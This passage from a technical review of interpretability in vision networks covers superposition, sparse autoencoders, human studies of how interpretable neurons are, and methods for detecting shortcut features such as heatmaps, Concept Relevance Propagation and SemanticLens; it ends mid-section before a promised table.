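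In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks learn arrangements like this. They trained a network to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

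In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's sum. A ReLU alone doesn't remove this because it is positive. Subtracting 0.31 from every sum before the ReLU would remove it, but would also lower the correct answer from 1 to 0.69.

A layer of *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so larger layers have room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real networks. Real photographs also differ from their setup because concepts such as snow and skis tend to appear together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a small network can arrange correlated features so that much of the interference helps. For example, if skis make snow more likely, a weak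 "snow" response to skis is a reasonable guess.

### Rotating the axes

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose one neuron detects cats and another detects cars, and we replace their activations with two mixtures:

- 0.71 × cat + 0.71 × car
- 0.71 × car − 0.71 × cat

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Both mixtures now respond to cats and cars, but there are still only two features, and their directions are still at right angles. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of superposition based on overlap between feature directions and on whether the features can be read back, rather than on what single neurons respond to.

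Rotation can also test whether neurons are special. Bau and colleagues considered two reasons why Network Dissection finds so many neurons that match concepts. Most directions in activation space might match some concept, making neurons just a convenient choice, or training might align the concepts with the neurons.

Zhou and colleagues took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, applied a random rotation and labelled the resulting mixtures as if they were channels. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. Smaller rotations caused a smaller drop. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and give the same answers, so only the match with human concepts got worse. They found a significant drop in a second network too. They also compared the best single channel for a concept with the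 best rotated mixture, and for most of the concepts they show, the single channel matched better.

Elhage and colleagues offer a reason for this. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from all other directions and encourages features to line up with them during training. They call these axes a privileged basis. No such step acts on the lists of numbers that pass between a transformer's blocks, so any rotation of them would work equally well. That may be another reason Ghiasi and colleagues got noise-like pictures from those lists and recognizable ones from the feed-forward neurons.

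### Random directions and principal components

Four years before the rotation test, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared the pictures that most activated single neurons with those that most activated random combinations of neurons. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, while those for one random combination shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, and that individual neurons are no better than random combinations for inspecting it.

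Their evidence was weak because it came from looking at a few top pictures per direction. Similar pictures tend to produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the top pictures in any direction will probably look alike. The rotation test by Bau and colleagues is much better evidence on whether neurons match concepts better than random directions do. It measured how well each channel's strongest responses marked out a concept over a whole labelled dataset, so it could detect differences that the top pictures alone would not show.

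Carefully chosen directions can summarize a layer's activations more compactly than single neurons can. Principal component analysis is a long-established way to choose them. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the others. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares these components with neurons in AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in activations, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share.

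That contrast was guaranteed, because principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variation. Two other results are more informative. In most layers, removing the components with the most variance damaged accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most variance. Dey and colleagues also showed 22 people two rows of images for each component or neuron, one ordered along that direction and the other shuffled, and asked which row showed a coherent progression. In every layer, people did better on average with components, though the gap was large in only some layers.

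Principal components can't undo superposition, however, because there are never more of them than neurons and they must be at right angles to each other. If the cat, car and snow features in the two-neuron example are equally common and independent, the activations vary equally in every direction. Any two perpendicular axes then count as principal components, so the analysis doesn't single out any of the three features.

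### Dictionaries of directions

Methods designed for this problem learn a set of directions, called a dictionary, and describe each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. One such method is non-negative matrix factorization, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and CRAFT used to group neurons. It usually learns a small dictionary for one image or one class.

A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of directions for a whole layer. It is a small network, trained separately from the image network, that takes the layer's activations *a* and calculates a strength for each feature:

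z = ReLU(E a + e).

It then uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

â = D z + d.

Each column of the table *D* is one feature direction, *E* is a table of weights for detecting the features, and *e* and *d* are constants. Training adjusts all four to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i z_i,

where the first term is the squared error of the copy and the second penalizes active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Another version, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *K* largest strengths.

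The two-neuron example is a sparse autoencoder of this kind. If both *E* and *D* contain the three arrows and the constants are zero, a cat's activations of (1, 0) become the strengths 1, 0 and 0, and the cat arrow turns these back into (1, 0). In a real network nobody knows the arrows in advance, so training has to find them from the activations alone. It looks for directions that describe each picture with only a few active features, and researchers hope these are the directions the network uses.

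Features learned by an autoencoder are an alternative to single neurons, but they can miss part of what the network computes. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the final layers of six vision transformers, with 7,680 features for most models and 38 active at a time. The autoencoders' reconstructions captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in the activations. An explanation based on these features omits whatever the network does with the rest, and even a small part of the variation can have a large effect on a logit.

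The features also depend on the autoencoder's random start. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different start and counted a feature as stable if the second autoencoder had a feature within 60 degrees of it. Even by this lenient standard, 84% of the features were stable for one model but only about half were for two others, which makes it hard to argue that every feature is a natural part of the network.

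In feature splitting, the autoencoder divides one feature of the network among several dictionary entries. A small dictionary might contain a single "dog" feature, while a larger one has separate entries for terriers, hounds and spaniels. A ranking by attribution could place each entry low even if dogs as a whole mattered most. Neither dictionary is clearly wrong, so someone has to choose how fine the explanation should be.

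Shi and colleagues describe a more worrying result by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. On several common evaluations, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones. A direction can therefore score well for interpretability even if the autoencoder has learned little about the network. Adebayo and colleagues gave a similar warning about saliency maps that stay much the same when a network's weights are randomized. Shi and colleagues respond to this problem by grading claims about a feature by their evidence, and the highest grades require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

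### Nine networks, then 835

A separate question is how well people can recognize what a neuron or direction responds to. The best evidence comes from four studies based on the forced-choice test that Borowski and colleagues introduced.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether progress in image recognition had made neurons easier to understand. This was plausible because a bigger network has more neurons and so less need to use one neuron for several features. They tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, including some trained on 400 million pictures. Over 1,900 online workers saw images that strongly or weakly activated a neuron, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

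People were right roughly 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, while ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse. Synthesized pictures helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both, which extends Borowski and colleagues' finding beyond GoogLeNet. The researchers made none for the vision transformers because no method was generally accepted.

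The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, where the new photographs are the most and least activating in ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task for two networks with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where photographs still activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of pictures do. In the harder version of the task with synthesized pictures, tested on one network, people did little better than guessing. People had evidently learned what activates a neuron most strongly but little about the rest of its behaviour.

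Testing every neuron with people would be far too expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar two images look. The model compares both new photographs with the reference images, and the difference gives an estimated probability of choosing correctly. This score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that they estimated was possible with so few human answers per neuron. They then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest neurons in two networks, and 236 new participants also found the first group easy and the second hard.

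They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, which supports Olah and colleagues' impression that its neurons are unusually meaningful. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable neurons, with a correlation of about −0.5. The most interpretable neurons scored about the same in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from neurons that were nearly uninterpretable.

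Two of their results bear on superposition. Neurons in wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons forces features to share them. This is only a correlation, and width is also correlated with other things, such as depth. They also tried two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference between the learned features and the original neurons. They describe that analysis as exploratory, but it gives a reason not to assume that learned features will always be easier to interpret.

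### Neurons against learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) made the comparison directly in three experiments with people. They recruited 481 participants, of whom 392 passed the checks. The paper's current version, from March 2026, covers two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

They picked 80 neurons from each network and matched each one with a learned direction. To find a neuron's match, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They preferred factorization to sparse autoencoders because it is more stable and because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which activations after a ReLU never have.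 Each participant took the forced-choice test with either neurons or learned directions.

In the first experiment, people could often succeed without recognizing the pattern. If the weakly activating images all showed monkeys, they could rule out whichever new photograph showed a monkey. For the other two experiments, the researchers therefore looked for weakly activating images that showed the same kinds of subject as the strongly activating ones.

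| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions did better every time, and in ResNet50 the gap nearly doubled when the shortcut became harder to use. Accuracy with learned directions also rose in deeper layers, while the trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically significant. Measured by activation times gradient, the directions were about as important to the network as the neurons in ResNet50, and slightly more important in VGG16.

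This is the strongest evidence that a single neuron isn't the easiest unit for people to recognize, though the difference is fairly modest. Participants were right about three-quarters of the time with neurons, so a neuron is often usable even when a better unit exists. The directions came from a dictionary fitted to one neuron's top photographs, and Colin and colleagues say future work should test dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activations. Explaining a new prediction would require a whole-layer dictionary.

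The choice of unit also changed the comparison between networks. With neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable. With learned directions, ResNet50 came out ahead. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction *d* in a layer of *p* neurons lines up with a single neuron:

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries, none of which is negative, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The measure is 1 for a direction that uses one neuron and 0 for one that uses all of them equally. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction would score 0.45 if it used about 166 of them equally, and 0.40 if it used about 195, so these directions draw on a large part of the layer.

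ResNet50's lower value supports the claim that its learned directions line up less well with its neurons. Colin and colleagues go further and take it as a sign of greater superposition, but the rotated cat and car neurons would also give a low value without any superposition.

### Six vision transformers and a test with empty explanations

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin and colleagues examined the forced-choice test itself. They took two of the networks from the 2023 study and replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, which give almost no information about what the neuron detects. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating images still helped them rule out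 one answer.

The earlier scores were therefore too high, and by different amounts. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26, which reverses their order of interpretability. The same problem could affect the comparison of neurons with learned directions, since nobody has measured a baseline for either. Matching the subjects of the images should have reduced the problem, though Colin and colleagues thought the matching was only partly successful.

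In the new tests, participants see a synthesized picture of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active. Some participants then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others describe the feature in words, and a version of CLIP scores how well each description fits the photographs. Neither task offers a wrong answer that participants could eliminate. The table gives the results for six vision transformers, along with the quality of the autoencoders that supplied the features. Guessing would score 50 for clicks and about 0.19 for descriptions.

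| Model | Click score | Description score | Variation captured | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 71% | 65% |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 72% | 80% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 80% | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 82% | 51% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 73% | 50% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 90% | 77% |

The last four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of pictures without a fixed list of classes and can then be used for many tasks. All four scored lower than ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels, on both tests. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score.

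These results concern features from sparse autoencoders, so they can't show whether neurons would have done better or worse. A poor autoencoder could also cause a low score, but the table contains little evidence of this. The autoencoders reconstruct ViT-S and ViT-B almost equally well, yet the two models' click scores differ by nearly six points. Using only the stable features changed no model's click score by more than about three points.

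Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that correlate with how interpretable its features are. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of a picture, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score. They found no significant correlation between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy, and concluded that the two are largely independent.

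That conclusion is too strong for a sample of six models. The correlation between accuracy and the click score was −0.48, close to the correlation of about −0.5 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found across 835 networks. The studies measured different things, but six models are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from none. The small sample also weakens the positive findings. Colin and colleagues report 27 correlations, and one or two would probably pass the usual threshold by chance. The result for concentrated activity is more convincing than most because it held for the descriptions as well as the clicks, but it needs testing on more models.

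### Whether any small unit will do

A more basic objection is that networks may be too complex for any such decomposition. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it may be impossible to compress a huge network into an account a person could follow, and that researchers should therefore start from its large-scale behaviour and work down.

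Superposition gives the objection some support. In the two-neuron example, a later neuron connected to "cat" with a weight of 1 is automatically connected to "car" and "snow" with weights of −0.5. A network with thousands of features would have a great many of these accidental connections. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, suggests that researchers may be able to explain a network fully only if they can ignore these connections.

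However, explaining one answer is a smaller task than explaining a whole network. Bau and colleagues did not need to know what the rest of the layer did to show that 20 neurons were nearly enough to recognize ski resorts. Shi and colleagues report that features from imperfect dictionaries have been useful for detecting and changing particular behaviours. For a single photograph, a researcher can also measure the interference by removing a feature and checking whether the logit falls as much as the explanation predicts.

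## Finding a model's shortcuts with heatmaps, with neurons and with both

People often want an explanation because they worry that a network gives right answers for bad reasons. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is something in the training pictures that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network that detected hip fractures by relying on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. Ordinary testing can miss such a shortcut because test pictures from the same hospital contain it too.

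An explanation can show that a network uses a feature, but a person who knows the subject has to decide whether that feature is a shortcut. For example, a network's weights don't indicate that a hospital's tag on an X-ray is irrelevant to a child's age.

### Heatmaps when nobody suspects the shortcut

Heatmaps have a good reputation for finding a model's shortcuts, partly because an early demonstration showed that a network was recognizing wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, who also led the randomization tests of saliency maps, asked whether explanations still help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

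The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so they would know the right answer. One network estimated children's age groups from X-rays of their hands, and the training X-rays of children before puberty all had a hospital tag reading "MGH". For other networks, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to X-rays that the network had put in another age group and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on a shortcut if its answer changed more than 85% of the time, and as clean if its answer changed less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

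The table shows how visually similar the heatmaps for the tag are. On the researchers' scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged X-rays, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
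| Clean network on tagged X-rays, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut. All four methods marked the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it (first row), but the values are nearly as high for a network that ignored it (second row). A tag has sharp edges, and gradient maps tend to emphasize edges whatever the network has learned.

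The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this user. The scores alone don't quite establish that. Three of the methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity, so their maps did differ between the two networks. But a user rarely has a clean network for comparison, and an untagged X-ray has no tag for a heatmap to mark. The blurred background was harder still to detect, and no method reliably revealed it even when it was in the picture.

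The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that classified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses in advance. Half the participants knew about possible shortcuts.

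With no explanation, the median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 4. Among participants who hadn't been warned, each kind of explanation lowered it to 3, which suggests that they doubted the network but didn't reject it. The median fell to 2 only among warned participants who saw TCAV results. Heatmaps and TCAV still helped unwarned participants a little, because those who saw either one gave the clean network a higher median rating, 4.

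These results don't favour neurons over pixels. TCAV uses directions in the network's activation space, but somebody still has to think of the right concept to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods on this task.

### Asking what each important neuron detects

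A different approach is to go through the neurons that matter most to a class and check whether each one detects something that belongs to the object. People can then recognize a shortcut when they see it, without having to guess it beforehand. Singla and Feizi did this for 232 ImageNet classes in *Salient ImageNet* (2021). They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it only tends to appear with the object, like fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

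They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because earlier work had found the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked them by

importance of neuron *j* for class *i* = r_j(i) · w_ij,

where r_j(i) is the neuron's average activation over pictures that the network assigns to the class, and w_ij is the weight from the neuron to the class's logit. A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the logit on average. This is exact, because only a weighted sum separates the last hidden layer from the logits.

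For each class, online workers examined the top five neurons. For each neuron, they saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more strongly. The heatmaps and altered pictures complemented each other. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the neuron was responding to the wires. Five workers judged each neuron, and the majority judgment was used.

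Of the 1,160 combinations of neuron and class, the workers judged 160 to be spurious. These were spread across 93 classes, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five neurons were spurious. A second group of workers checked whether each of the 160 neurons still responded to the same thing in pictures of its class that activated it less strongly, and found that 152 did.

Those judgements describe what the neurons detect in one specially trained network. To find out whether ordinary networks depend on the same things, Singla and Feizi used the neurons' heatmaps as masks and added noise to the marked regions:

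x + σ(z · m),

where x is the picture, z is random noise, m is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They preferred noise to blacking out a region because black rectangles would have been unlike anything in training.

A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures in the class "drake" (a male duck). Mild noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while the same noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across four standard networks, noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise in core ones. That comparison is less well controlled than the one for drakes, because the pictures with spurious masks weren't always the same as those with core masks.

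Whether relying on water is a fault depends on what the network is for. Water is good evidence for a duck, but relying on it becomes a problem when the network has to recognize ducks on grass.

The method can also miss shortcuts. Singla and Feizi found more spurious neurons ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, so they probably missed some by stopping at five. They also say that the method may not work for shortcuts that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. And because they didn't plant any shortcuts, nobody can tell what share they found, which Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiment to measure.

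### Neurons that read

Inspecting neurons can also help explain an odd error. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP's image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". A person detector in the older InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Goh and colleagues call the CLIP neurons multimodal. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons interpretable and another 18% polysemantic.

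Such neurons are useful for captioning, but they can make a model treat a written word as the thing it names. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the research, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By making this neuron fire, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. They also wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwritten words in ordinary photographs often caused misclassifications too.

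This discovery came only partly from studying neurons. According to the article's contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He suggested the attacks after the team found that CLIP was using text to classify pictures. A heatmap of the meerkat would probably have highlighted the writing too. Studying the neurons helps to explain why the writing has this effect and to find attacks that are hard to guess, such as adding dollar signs to a picture so that CLIP classifies it as a piggy bank.

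The same survey found associations that would be undesirable in a deployed system, including a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. But a list of neurons doesn't cover everything a model has learned. CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, though OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron. The researchers suspect that a direction or some more complicated structure stores this information, so an audit of single neurons would miss a shortcut stored the same way.

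Misleading text in pictures is still a problem for newer models. *SCAM* (2025) collected 1,162 real photographs containing misleading words and found that these significantly lowered the performance of vision-language models. *Dyslexify* traced the effect in CLIP to particular attention heads in the second half of the network. Switching off those heads improved performance on pictures with misleading text by up to 22.06%, without retraining.

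### Following one channel back to the pixels

Singla and Feizi's workers needed to know what each neuron detected and where, but the heatmaps they saw showed only where a neuron was active. A neuron can be active without affecting the answer. Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, instead maps the part of a prediction that passes through a chosen channel. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation and has four steps:

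1. Run the network on a picture and take the logit of one class as the relevance to share out.
2. Pass the relevance back one layer at a time. If neuron *j* has relevance R_j, the earlier neuron *i* receives

   R_i←j = (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j,

   where a_i is its activation, w_ij is the weight between them, and the sum covers all of *j*'s inputs. Each earlier neuron adds up what it receives.
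3. At the layer of interest, set the relevance of every channel to zero except the chosen one.
4. Continue back to the pixels to get a heatmap for that channel alone.

Suppose the logit for "safe" is 10, of which a channel for writing has a relevance of 4 and a channel for dials has 6. An ordinary heatmap would mix the two. CRP sets the dial channel's relevance to zero and passes back only the 4. If two earlier neurons contributed 6 and 2 to the writing channel's weighted sum, they receive 3 and 1. The finished heatmap also adds up to 4, the writing channel's share of the logit. The channels' shares always add up to the logit, but removing a channel would not necessarily lower the logit by that channel's share.

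The method also selects example pictures in which a channel was most relevant to the prediction, rather than those that activate the channel most. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* shows the difference on a photograph of a safe. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band with a watermark across it. The pictures that most activated the responsible channels suggested white strokes in general, while the most relevant pictures showed white strokes in written characters. The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant channels in that band one after another and found that the watermark had helped the network, but that the network could still recognize the safe without it.

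They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers turned out to have similar watermarks, some almost invisible. A person looking at heatmaps one by one might never have connected them. The same channel also helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it could damage predictions unrelated to watermarks.

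In the black-border user study described earlier, with 25 participants per method, CRP had significantly higher overall accuracy than each of the four heatmap methods. Because the participants knew about the border, the study corresponds to the easier condition in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. It is mainly evidence that CRP helps people confirm a shortcut they already suspect.

### Searching a network with words

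The search for watermarks began with one photograph that happened to contain one. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, developed with some of the same researchers, makes it possible to search all of a layer's neurons at once. For each neuron, it collects the pictures that activate the neuron most and uses CRP to crop them to the part that matters. A version of CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of about 30 lists represents the neuron. A user can then type "watermark" and rank the neurons by

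cos(q, v_k) − cos(q₀, v_k),

where v_k is the list for neuron *k*, q is the list for the typed word and q₀ is the list for an empty prompt. The cosine is higher when two lists are more alike.

A search finds watermarks only if someone thinks to look for them. An audit avoids this by comparing the neurons relevant to a class with a list of legitimate concepts and a list of known shortcuts, and picking out the neurons that match neither. For the class "ox" in a ResNet-50, a person inspected the unmatched neurons and found some for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which tend to appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. Dreyer and colleagues could then add these concepts to the list of shortcuts. In an audit of 26 more classes, every class had some relevant neurons for backgrounds or shortcuts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

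They checked the result for oxen with generated pictures that contained no ox. When a picture had only one of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, its "ox" logit made it easy to tell from real pictures of oxen. When all three appeared together, the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers more than half of the time. So the shortcuts found through the neurons had a real effect, but it was large only when several of them appeared together.

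SemanticLens is only as reliable as the model that compares the crops. CLIP confuses objects with words, so a neuron whose crops contain writing could easily get a misleading description. A general-purpose CLIP may also be inadequate for specialized pictures. To audit a network that detects melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They found neurons for red skin, rulers and blue plasters, and all three affected predictions.

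The researchers switched off those neurons, 40 of the 512 in the last hidden layer, and accuracy on clean pictures of melanoma rose slightly. But adding a red tint to harmless lesions still lowered accuracy on them by more than 20%. The search had evidently found only some of the neurons that responded to red skin, and the network could still use the shortcut through the others, as with the two snow neurons. Retraining on pictures with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints placed at random greatly reduced the tint's effect.

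### When the evidence is something missing

All of these methods detect things that are present in a picture. Heatmaps mark its pixels, and neuron labels usually come from pictures that activate a neuron strongly. But a network can also rely on something being missing. Goh and colleagues noticed that CLIP's neurons often had a kind of opposite that lowered their activation. The activation of a neuron that responded to Donald Trump fell roughly three to six standard deviations below zero for most of the pictures they found by searching for "black rights" and "gay rights".

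Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give this a precise definition. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept lowers its activation:

a(picture with the concept) < a(picture without it).

Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive activation, which may be another concept or just a constant. For example, an Irish setter detector could respond to a setter's snout and feet, but respond less if the image also contains another breed's snout.

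Their simplest trained example has two classes of small images. Both contain between 8 and 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and images in the first class also contain one green pixel. The network learned an output for "no green pixel" that rises with the other colours and falls with green. With made-up weights, it could be

S = 0.1n − 2g,

where *n* is the number of other coloured pixels and *g* is the number of green ones. An image with ten other pixels and no green scores 1. A heatmap of this score gives 0.1 to each of the ten pixels and nothing to the missing green one, although the ten pixels say nothing about the class. The pictures that most activate the output have the same problem, because they contain no green either.

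The remedy for heatmaps is non-target attribution, which explains a class's score on pictures from other classes. If we explain the class "no green pixel" on an image that contains one, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the green pixel gets −2. Software that drops the minus sign would mark the green pixel as important without showing that it counts against the class.

For neurons, the remedy is to look for images that minimize the activation before the ReLU. In the trained network, this revealed that green suppressed the second output. It also revealed that non-green pixels suppressed the first output, although those pixels did not help tell the classes apart.

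### Pasting in what a neuron avoids

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in real classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classification step, they found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel square into a random corner of each photograph and measured the channel's average activation again. The squares were either random or taken from the image regions that activated the channel most or least.

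| Network | No square | Random square | Most activating square | Least activating square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The transformer's row uses a different measure, the lowest activation among its patches, so its values can be compared only with each other. In all three networks, the least activating squares lowered activation much more than random ones. The random squares also covered a corner and introduced unnatural edges, so neither effect can explain the difference.

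The experiment also tested the NOT in Mu and Andreas's logical formulas. Squares showing a concept that a formula excluded lowered VGG19's activation only slightly, to 2.51 from the 2.53 measured with random squares on the same channels. This small drop fits the earlier reading of "NOT blue".

The inhibitory effect was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of the 768 neurons in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that encoded absence is systematic. The high counts are less surprising given that the definition covers anything that lowers an activation, and the researchers chose squares that had low activations. A channel could pass this test even if the suppression never affected a network's answer.

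Their test of predictions is therefore more informative. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating squares along the photograph's edges. The network's answer changed 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random squares. But a square showing another breed's snout also adds evidence for that breed. When they allowed only changes that raised no neuron's activation, the answer changed 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random squares. So what is missing from an image affects predictions, but most of the 84% probably came from what the squares added. Using squares for only one channel may also have kept the 8.2% low.

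Hesse and colleagues looked more closely at a few channels and found that these often combined evidence for one class with evidence against a similar one. For instance, a channel important for Border collies was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked three of eight candidate squares per channel by hand to make the pictures easier to read. In the full sets, some channels were suppressed by several different things.

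### A shortcut that works in reverse

A missing object can also be a shortcut. In a public collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding a patch to every benign training picture and to none of the malignant ones. A network can then treat a patch as evidence for "benign" or a missing patch as evidence for "malignant".

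A common correction adds a penalty during training for any attribution inside the patch. Usually this covers only the score for the correct class, here "benign". Hesse and colleagues added the "malignant" score, so that training minimized

loss + λ(|A_benign| + |A_malignant|),

where each A is the attribution inside the patch for one of the two scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fair comparison, the usual correction counted |A_benign| twice. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, averaged over five training runs.

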